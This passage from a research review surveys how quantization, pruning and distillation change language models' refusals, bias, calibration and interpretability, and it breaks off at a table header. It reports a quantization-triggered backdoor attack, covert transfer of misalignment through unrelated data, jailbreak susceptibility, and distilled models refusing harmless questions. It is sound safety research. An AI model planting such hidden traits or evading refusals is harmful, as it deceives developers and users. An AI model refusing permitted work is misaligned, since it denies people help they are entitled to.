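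Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68.18 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.49, so a developer who looked only at quality would have preferred it to the original.

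Those refusal rates come from software that looks for typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model judge the answers, which gave these results by format:

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, language-model judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
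| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

At 5, 6 and 8 bits, every model's refusal rate changed by less than 3 points. Losses were smaller when measured by the judge than by phrase matching. The largest change with GPTQ was 51 points instead of 68, and the 3-bit case would no longer reach the 10-point threshold. But refusal rates in the worst AWQ and GPTQ files collapsed under both measures.

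The number of bits can't explain the pattern, because the 4-bit GGUF files kept their refusals and most of the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ files did not. One possible cause is that the calibration samples for AWQ and GPTQ contain few requests that call for a refusal. Software differences, such as the way each program formats a request, may also account for part of the gap, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in others.

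Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the versions of each of the six models. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is evidence against a strong link that holds for every model, but it doesn't show that the true relationship changes direction between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model would be equally likely to have a positive or a negative correlation, and a pairing would have mixed signs by chance 31 times out of 32.

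These failures were unintended, but Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can also exploit quantization to make a model behave harmfully only after it is quantized.

### Why internal measurements missed the failures

Developers could run fewer safety tests if they could identify the dangerous versions by measuring something inside the model. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ files and their originals. The most direct one concerned the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction of this kind largely controls whether a model refuses.

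Kadadekar measured the cosine of the angle between the direction in each quantized model and the direction in its original. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in every quantized version, an angle of at most about 14 degrees, even in versions that had lost most of their refusals.

A quantized model can keep the original's refusal direction but stop refusing, because the cosine doesn't measure how far activations move along that direction. Suppose a model refuses when a request moves its activations at least 10 units along the refusal direction. A harmful request moves them 11 units in the original model but 9 in the quantized one, so the quantized model complies even though the direction is the same. The original's decision margin was only 1 unit, and rounding reduced the movement by 2. Kadadekar did not measure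 these distances and suggests doing so next.

The other measurements did no better. Neither the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer nor its general confidence separated dangerous versions from safe ones. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true in the safe versions. With only 11 quantized files to compare, Kadadekar could have missed a moderate relationship.

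The wording of the refusals was a better guide. Models that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways, whereas the original used a few stock phrases. Kadadekar combined four features of the wording into a score. The score flagged all nine hidden dangers for full safety testing, along with a tenth version that narrowly missed the definition, and placed 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs on those same 45 versions, so the score might do worse on new models. It also saves less work than it seems to, because calculating it requires a set of the model's refusals.

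### How much of the change comes from the test?

More varied refusals are also harder to count. Software that looks for stock phrases may miss a refusal in unfamiliar words and record it as a failure. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, worked out when such errors matter. Let π be the true share of answers that are refusals, s the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. The measured refusal rate is

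m = s · π + f · (1 − π)

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never counts other responses as refusals. If it recognizes 90% of the original model's refusals but only 80% of the quantized model's, the measured refusal rate falls from 54% to 48% although the behaviour hasn't changed. If the detector's error rates are the same for both models and it is better than chance, it can make a real difference look smaller, but it can't create one.

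Abbas and colleagues then tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using LLM.int8() at 8 bits and NF4 at 4 bits, two quantization options built into a popular software library. Their first refusal detector found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified in a sample weighted towards difficult cases. Among other faults, it did not recognize curly apostrophes.

With a corrected detector, 4-bit quantization lowered the average refusal rate by 4.7 points. After the human labels were used to adjust for the remaining errors, the estimated drop was 3.6 points, and the estimated rise in harmful compliance was 2.6 points. Safety therefore did decline, but by less than it first appeared. The adjusted figures rest on 90 labelled answers to harmful requests, and they assume that answers the automated tools classified the same way were equally likely to be harmful at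 both precisions. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear.

The effect varied greatly between models. At 4 bits, the rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose by 18.5 points for SmolLM2-1.7B and by 0.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B. Kadadekar had measured losses of 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ for Llama 3.2 1B. Abbas and colleagues did not test those two methods, so the contrast may be due to the quantizer or to other differences in set-up. Because results vary this much, finding out how a particular file behaves requires testing it.

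Mild compression can also leave safety unchanged or slightly improve it. At 8 bits, refusals across the eight models rose by about 1 point and harmful compliance fell by 1 point. Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal, who found that standard 4-bit quantization barely affected most models' safety and that the randomness setting used to generate text mattered more.

A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, because the model may be refusing harmless requests. In one test, quantizing to 4 bits raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on harmless requests by 22.4 percentage points and lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 15.2 points. The average across all eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%.

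Results on truthfulness depended even more on the scoring. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. Abbas and colleagues scored SmolLM2-1.7B in several ways on the same questions:

| How the test scores the model's choice | Change in accuracy at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of each answer | +9.8 |
| Total log-probability of each answer | +0.8 |
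| Letter of the chosen answer, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Letter of the chosen answer, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, also depended on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change after quantization in any of 48 comparisons when they scored the text of each answer, but they found one in 10 of 32 when the model chose a letter. The standard order lists the correct answer first, and quantization had changed how often the models picked the first option, regardless of its content. These tests therefore give no dependable evidence that quantization made such small models less truthful. They also cover only choices between given answers, and a model may behave differently when it writes its own.

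### Comparing compression methods

In early research on larger models, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested eight aspects of trustworthiness and found moderate quantization largely harmless, according to Abbas and colleagues' summary. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) then examined 66 quantized variants and found safety losses that depended on the model and partly on the quantization method.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared quantization, pruning and distillation on more than 40 datasets. They expressed each result as a percentage of the original model's score, so a figure above 100 means that the compressed model did better. Their main results for truthfulness, safety and fairness include:

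| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: truthfulness | safety | fairness | Qwen2.5-7B: truthfulness | safety | fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 91 | 98 | 68 | 93 | 93 | 103 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93 | 84 | 77 | 94 | 87 | 72 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 91 | 102 | 70 | 95 | 96 | 67 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 89 | 101 | 85 | 94 | 77 | 58 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 92 | 101 | 71 | 97 | 78 | 67 |
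| Distilled student | 54 | 84 | 75 | 96 | 72 | 124 |

SmoothQuant rounds the activations as well as the weights. The Llama student was distilled with Minitron-Width and the Qwen student with Low-Rank Clone, so their rows are not a comparison of the two teachers.

GPTQ lowered the safety scores of Llama and Qwen by 13 to 16%. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in the four GPTQ-quantized models classified as hidden dangers. Under Wanda pruning, Llama lost 60% of its reasoning score but kept its safety score, while Qwen kept 79% of its reasoning score but only 77% of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, compared with 0.73 to 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness to unusual inputs, and ethics.

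Truthfulness therefore tends to decline along with general ability, so a quality test gives some warning, but safety needs its own test. The correlation for fairness was 0.36, below the roughly 0.48 needed for significance with 17 combinations, so a moderate link remains possible.

The safety score used by Von Rad and colleagues also averages resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. A compressed model that became generally more compliant could lose points on the first two and gain them on the third, leaving the average nearly the same. A score near 100 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than separate results for each behaviour would be.

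Someone with little memory to spare can also use a small model trained from scratch instead of compressing a larger one. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 63 to 64% on tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, while four models with 0.5 billion parameters or fewer averaged 45 to 52%. At 4 bits, the larger model's weights take up about 0.75 GB, less than the 1 GB that half a billion weights need at 16 bits. The larger model was also trained from scratch, so its advantage comes from its size, which quantization made possible within that memory.

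These averages can mislead because a fairness score can rise without the model becoming fairer. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its fairness score doubled from 36 to 72%, while ethics fell from 81 to 60% and robustness from 72 to 47%. The pruned model may have scored higher because it stopped giving the definite answers that a fairness test penalizes, and probably not because it became fairer. Abbas and colleagues cite a study in which apparent reductions in bias often came with more abstention. With fairness scores excluded, the 4-bit Qwen still does better than the four smaller models, averaging 60 to 62% against their 45 to 53%.

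Lin and colleagues advise against pruning. Pruning Gemma 1.1 7B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT lowered its average score from 64% to 54%. They found that quantization did much less damage, and they preferred GPTQ to AWQ. But they did not test refusals, on which GPTQ did badly in the other two studies. Llama 3.2 1B lost only 2.4 points on their average under GPTQ, but in Kadadekar's tests the same model's refusals had collapsed under that method.

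### Stereotypes after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal studied pruning and stereotypes in more detail. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which a short text mentions two people and the question asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. In the questions they chose, the text does not contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown".

Removing half the weights of Mistral-7B with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. The pruned model gave at least one stereotyped answer on 41% of the questions where the original had given none in five attempts. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini hardly changed on average at the same level of pruning. With 70% of the weights removed, all three got much worse.

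Rath and Maliakkal call this an amplification of bias, but their figures suggest a different explanation for the results at 70%. They report the shares of stereotyped and "unknown" answers, and subtracting both from 100% gives the share that named the other person.

| Model | Stereotyped person | Other person | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 28.2% | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 70% pruned | 40.5% | 33.0% | 26.5% |
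| Gemma-2-9b, original | 6.5% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9b, 70% pruned | 33.2% | 33.1% | 33.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, original | 14.9% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 70% pruned | 38.1% | 34.9% | 27.0% |

When the original Mistral named a person, it chose the stereotyped one 71% of the time, compared with 55% after pruning. For Gemma, the figure fell from 92% to 50%, which is chance level. Heavy pruning mostly destroyed the models' ability to recognize that they lacked the information to answer. This would still harm people, since the pruned models accuse someone without evidence far more often, but the remedy would be to restore the models' caution rather than to remove a prejudice.

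Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights most active on ordinary text and discards weights that matter for withholding judgement, but they did not test this explanation. They also found that the pruned models were no smaller on disk and no faster on Apple hardware.

With quantization, changes in bias can cancel out in the average, as changes in accuracy do. Rath and Maliakkal cite Hua and colleagues' finding that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%.

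### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions may miss stereotypes that appear when a model writes freely. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reported that quantized models still refused harmful requests and passed multiple-choice bias tests, but produced stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open-ended answers. Ferrara concluded that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased", and called for new tests of compressed models.

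An early version of *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of compression and found stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at an intermediate level and 26.6% at 1 bit. It acknowledges that an increase with compression is uncertain. A more serious problem is that the comparison did not include the uncompressed model, so it cannot show whether compression caused the stereotyped answers.

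A revised version of the paper added that comparison. Ferrara gave each model 320 prompts in eight languages, collected five answers to each, and had Anthropic's Claude label them. The uncompressed Qwen endorsed a stereotype in 29.5% of its answers, and the compressed versions did so in 29.8 to 32.1%. With Google's Gemini as the judge, the figures were 27.1% for the original and 25.4 to 28.8% for the compressed versions. Compression may have added a point or two, but nearly all the stereotyping was already present in the uncompressed model. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by 9.5 to 15.1 points, though reasoning barely helped Google's Gemma.

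Ferrara did find damage from compression in a second test, which asked the models to continue 160 article openings that expressed hostility towards a group. The uncompressed models often declined or wrote a correction into the article. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of such rebuttals changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 percentage points. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every version tested. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so it is unknown where the loss begins. File names are an unreliable guide to bits per weight, since one file labelled "2-bit" averaged 2.79.

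The compressed models replaced the rebuttals with different kinds of answers. Qwen simply repeated the opening in 26% of its answers at 2.79 bits and in 53% at 2.27 bits. Gemma at 2.22 bits endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points according to Claude but only 5 according to Gemini. Endorsements rose most clearly in Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another developer had trained from Qwen, from the original's 7.7% to 28.1%. Gemini also found a large increase.

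To check the judges, one person labelled 80 of the answers. Claude's estimate of the endorsement rate was close to the human's (14.1% against 14.8%), but its estimate of the rebuttal rate was much higher (76% against 47%). The sizes of the falls in rebuttals are therefore less certain than the rise in Bonsai's endorsements.

Standard checks would have only partly warned a developer about Bonsai. Its accuracy on BBQ fell by 7.7 points, but it still refused 98.8% of harmful requests, almost the same share as the original model.

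## What does a distilled student inherit from its teacher?

Unlike a quantized or pruned model, a distilled student has its own weights, so information about the teacher reaches it only through the training signal. Those weights may start as random numbers or come from another finished model, whose behaviors the student may keep. DeepSeek, for example, trained Qwen and Llama models on text written by R1. Some methods, including Minitron, instead start with a pruned copy of the teacher, but further training changes the remaining weights.

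### How closely students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished two properties that people often confuse, generalization (how well the student does on new data) and fidelity (how closely it matches the teacher). They measured fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer.

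They worked mostly with image classifiers and often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, a small network reached over 99% agreement with its teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a deeper network stayed below 80%, even when trained on many extra synthetic images.

Agreement also overstates how much the student inherited from its teacher. Two models that are right on 95% and 75% of inputs must agree on at least 70% of them, even if the models are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

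The main obstacle was the training process. One student matched an identical teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

When the teacher's trained weights made up a quarter or less of the student's starting weights (λ ≤ 0.25), the student still ended up far from the teacher, but at λ = 0.375 it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training did not help: agreement on test images was 77.1%, against 77.2% from a random start. Quantization and pruning avoid this problem because they start from the teacher's trained weights (λ = 1).

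Measurements on language models also show that students copy their teachers incompletely. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation made students' reasoning more similar to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but similarity correlated only weakly with performance. *EGAD* (2026) used Google's Gemini to rate how similar a GPT-2 student's answers were to its teacher's, and the best distillation method scored 76.5. It is unclear how much of that similarity came from distillation, because there was no student of a different teacher for comparison.

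Students can also inherit mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a very small GPT-style student on Shakespeare and found that distillation increased the student's agreement with its teacher mostly where the teacher was wrong. This may be because a student can learn many of the right answers from the data alone, whereas the errors are particular to the teacher.

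### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that has no apparent connection to them, which they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
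3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction.

Students trained on numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls name owls more often. Cloud and colleagues also tested code and written reasoning as training data, and misalignment as the teacher's trait.

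In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per trait and extended it to politicians. A Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students trained on such data also became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. The number lists gave almost no sign of the trait, and a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at telling them from control lists, where 0.5 is chance.

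The effect was uneven. Some students named their target animal less often than the control did, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case. Teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher's weights change by a small amount Δ, and the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on some input. The core of the argument is short. Let J be the matrix of slopes that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, a step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

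Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the input is about.

For example, a teacher and student might start with the same two weights, a and b, and output a·x₁ + b·x₂. If the teacher's a then rises by 1 and its b falls by 0.2, its output on the input (1, 1) is 0.8 higher than the student's. A training step with learning rate η therefore raises both of the student's weights by 0.8η, which moves its a towards the teacher's and its b away from it. The overlap between the two models' weight changes, measured by their dot product, is still positive, at 0.8η − 0.16η = 0.64η.

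This proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs would also reflect every other difference between the models. The teacher must also stay close to those weights, which may be why sharing untrained starting weights did not help in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where full training had moved the teacher far from where it started.

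The theorem doesn't cover the number experiments, because an instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. They found that adding the teacher's direction to a closely related model helped that model predict the teacher's number lists, but this did not work across model families. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, so it would push a related student in the same direction.

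Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is, and much of the dispute concerns LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

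*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the first result by using the best learning rate for each rank. With this change, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Developers often use penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values to prevent unwanted changes, but these penalties made transfer stronger.

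For compression, the most important question is how much the teacher and student must have in common, because a small student often comes from a different base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) systematically varied how much the two shared, using number lists and small Pythia and OLMo models.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
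|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a base model, but the effect was much weaker when they did not. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after the student had trained long enough to damage its language ability.

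Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the student acquired the teacher's preference for bears. But the smallest Pythia model acquired little of the preference from any of the larger ones, and compression also distills larger models into smaller ones. Much of the transfer came through the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss in one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained.

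Useful abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. In the best set-up, its accuracy rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from another model family did not improve and scored 9.5%, though direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%.

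### Refusals, confidence and reasoning

Safety behaviour is often lost in distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the instruction-tuned models scored 80% for safety and the distilled ones scored 20%. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, a closely related method, models also began refusing harmless questions. On short ethical judgements, their refusal rate rose from 0.5% to 82.7% and their accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%.

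Other tests show smaller losses. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the six models distilled from R1 with their base models and found that two measures of refusal fell by 1.3% and 4.9%. On the first measure, the students averaged 59.36%, and the average including R1 was 60.54%. If each model counted equally, R1 scored about 67.6%, roughly 8 points above its students' average, so on this measure the students stayed closer to their base models than to their teacher.

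Training a student directly on a safe teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make the student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried this on three models, and all three became easier to jailbreak and worse at school mathematics. Using only simple refusals made two of them somewhat safer than before, but Gemma-2-2B still became less safe, and the loss in mathematics remained.

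A teacher's reasoning can contribute to a student's unsafe behavior even when the teacher's answer is safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on R1's safe responses, including the reasoning, but the students remained easy to attack. The reasoning often showed risky patterns, such as failing to recognize that a request was dangerous. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused. A Qwen student of R1 behaved the same way, so both may have inherited this behavior from R1.

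Students can inherit poor calibration as well. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) used a teacher that was 74.5% confident on average but right only 44.7% of the time on a set of algebra problems. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. The researchers then trained a small probe network to predict answers from the teacher's activations, and used the probe's probabilities to train another student. That student was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. The teacher's activations thus held better information about its uncertainty than its outputs did.

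*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) explains that even a well-calibrated teacher can produce an overconfident student if the teacher has information the student lacks. In some training set-ups, the teacher sees extra evidence while scoring the student's answers. Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time with this evidence, and the student can be right only 60% of the time without it. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities will be 90% confident but 60% accurate. For agents, which act over many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers have hardly tested whether calibration transfers to smaller students.

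The evidence on reasoning is more favourable. One worry about reasoning models is that they settle on an answer first and then write a justification. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for full reasoning models and 25% for instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models' written reasoning seems to influence their answers more, although it could still omit some of the causes.

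Students perform worse when the teacher writes its reasoning to justify an answer it already has. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher the correct answer before it wrote its reasoning lowered the student's score on a mathematics test by 16.2 points. Checking that the final answers were correct could not reveal the problem.

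### What changes inside the student

Even where a student gives the same answers as its teacher, it may compute them differently. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2, on continuing number sequences hidden among other words. They disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled inputs, then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one.

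They looked first at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens:

| What the attention head does | Loss when disabled, teacher | Loss when disabled, student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 27.8% | no such head |
| Detects numbers | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Moves numbers to the final position | 41.6% | 72.8% |
| Finds the next number | 34.9% | 77.6% |

The student had dropped one function and relied far more heavily on single heads for the others. Two of the teacher's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, helped compute the next number, and the student had merged them into one. Another of the teacher's blocks slightly favoured the wrong number, and the student had no counterpart to it, so some of what distillation discards is harmful.

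Haskins and Adams found the same fragility in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama 3.1 8B with a 4-billion-parameter Minitron model. Across the three pairs, disabling a component did on average 2.6 to 4 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. Having fewer components explains some of the difference. DistilGPT2 has half as many heads as GPT2, so each would do twice the share of the work if the work were evenly divided, but the damage in that pair was four times as large. The students' lower tolerance for internal damage makes it plausible that they also cope less well with unusual inputs, but this experiment did not test that.

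Haskins and Adams also proposed a score for how similarly two models compute a task. It matches each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages

similarity × (1 − |teacher influence − student influence|)

over the pairs, where influence is the damage from disabling the component, scaled so that the largest in each model is 1. On number sequences, GPT2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89, although the BERT pair were closer in performance. Similar performance is thus a poor guide to similar computation. The scale needs care, since GPT2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77.

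### What could replace the teacher's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would be convenient to argue that the teacher is safe, that the student imitates the teacher, and that the student is therefore safe. The second step is too vague to support the conclusion, but a measurement can make it precise. If the teacher refuses a share r of harmful requests, and the two models differ on whether to refuse a share d of the same requests, then

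student's refusal rate ≥ r − d

If r is 99% and d is 5%, the student refuses at least 94% of harmful requests. Agreement on ordinary text can't replace d. If one text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the models can agree on 99.9% of texts while the student complies with every harmful request. Measuring d requires running the student on harmful requests, so a developer can count its refusals directly instead.

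The main evidence must therefore come from testing the student itself, including how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests and how accurate it is at each level of confidence. The teacher's safety case is still useful as a list of what to test. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost that matters for its intended use, and not treat a retained benchmark score as sufficient evidence of success.

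Hidden traits are harder to test for because testers may not know what to look for. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but still mentioned their target animal in everyday answers. Tests should therefore include open-ended tasks and, given Nief and colleagues' results, several system prompts. Records of the student's base model, its teacher and how the teacher produced the training text would show where strong subliminal transfer is most likely.

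A control student can help separate the teacher's influence from the effects of training. *Imprinting* (2026) trained each student on correct answers to science and mathematics questions from one of three teachers: an ordinary one, one inclined to accept harmful requests, and one inclined to avoid them. The questions were the same for every student, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Any systematic difference in the students' safety would therefore have to come from how the teachers wrote their answers.

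When tests reveal a loss, developers may be able to repair part of it without repeating the distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, adjusted GPT-2 students using pairs of good and bad answers while penalizing other changes in their output. The students' scores improved by 5 to 9% on ethical judgement and by 2 to 5% on truthfulness, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. A repair changes the student's weights, so the developer has to test the model again.

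## Do explanations of the original model still hold?

Behavioural tests, such as counting refusals, cover only the inputs that testers think to try. Researchers therefore also look inside models for informative activity, such as activity that marks a request as dangerous or an answer as false. They usually study the original model, and their findings may no longer apply once a developer compresses it. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns quantization and pruning. Haskins and Adams found that a distilled student can do the same task with different components, so researchers have to study it from scratch.

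### What a sparse autoencoder measures

The standard view is that a language model represents many more concepts than it has neurons. It stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these patterns. It takes the activations x at one point in the model and computes

z = σ(A·x + a),  x̂ = B·z + b

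The list z has one entry for each feature and is much longer than x. The function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Training adjusts A, a, B and b so that x̂ comes close to x while only a few features are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. To test a label, they can set the feature to zero, put the resulting x̂ back into the model and see how the output changes.

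Anyone who uses the original's SAE to audit a compressed model assumes that a text still produces much the same activations. Small shifts can matter because a feature is active only above a threshold. Suppose a feature is active when 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another exceeds 2. Activations of 2.0 and 1.5 give 2.4, so the feature is active. If rounding shifts them to 1.8 and 1.1, the sum is 1.96 and the feature is inactive. The auditor would conclude that the feature's concept was absent, although the model might treat the text exactly as before.

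SAEs are imperfect even on the model they were trained on. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block could be active at a time, so the features an SAE should find were known in advance. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on one block's output, then compared the vector each neuron adds to that output with the most similar SAE feature. The cosine similarity averaged 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a related tool that predicts a block's output from its input, reached 0.709.

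### Features after rounding

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran original and rounded models on the same text and applied the same SAE to the activations of both. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the SAE had 16,384 features and was applied at layer 12. Duan kept the 7,144 features that were active on more than one token in 1,000 and calculated the correlation between each feature's activity in the original and in the rounded model across about 500,000 tokens. Features with a correlation above 0.9 "survived", those below 0.5 were "damaged", and those in between are labelled "blurred" in the table.

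| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: survived | perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | blurred | damaged | perplexity |
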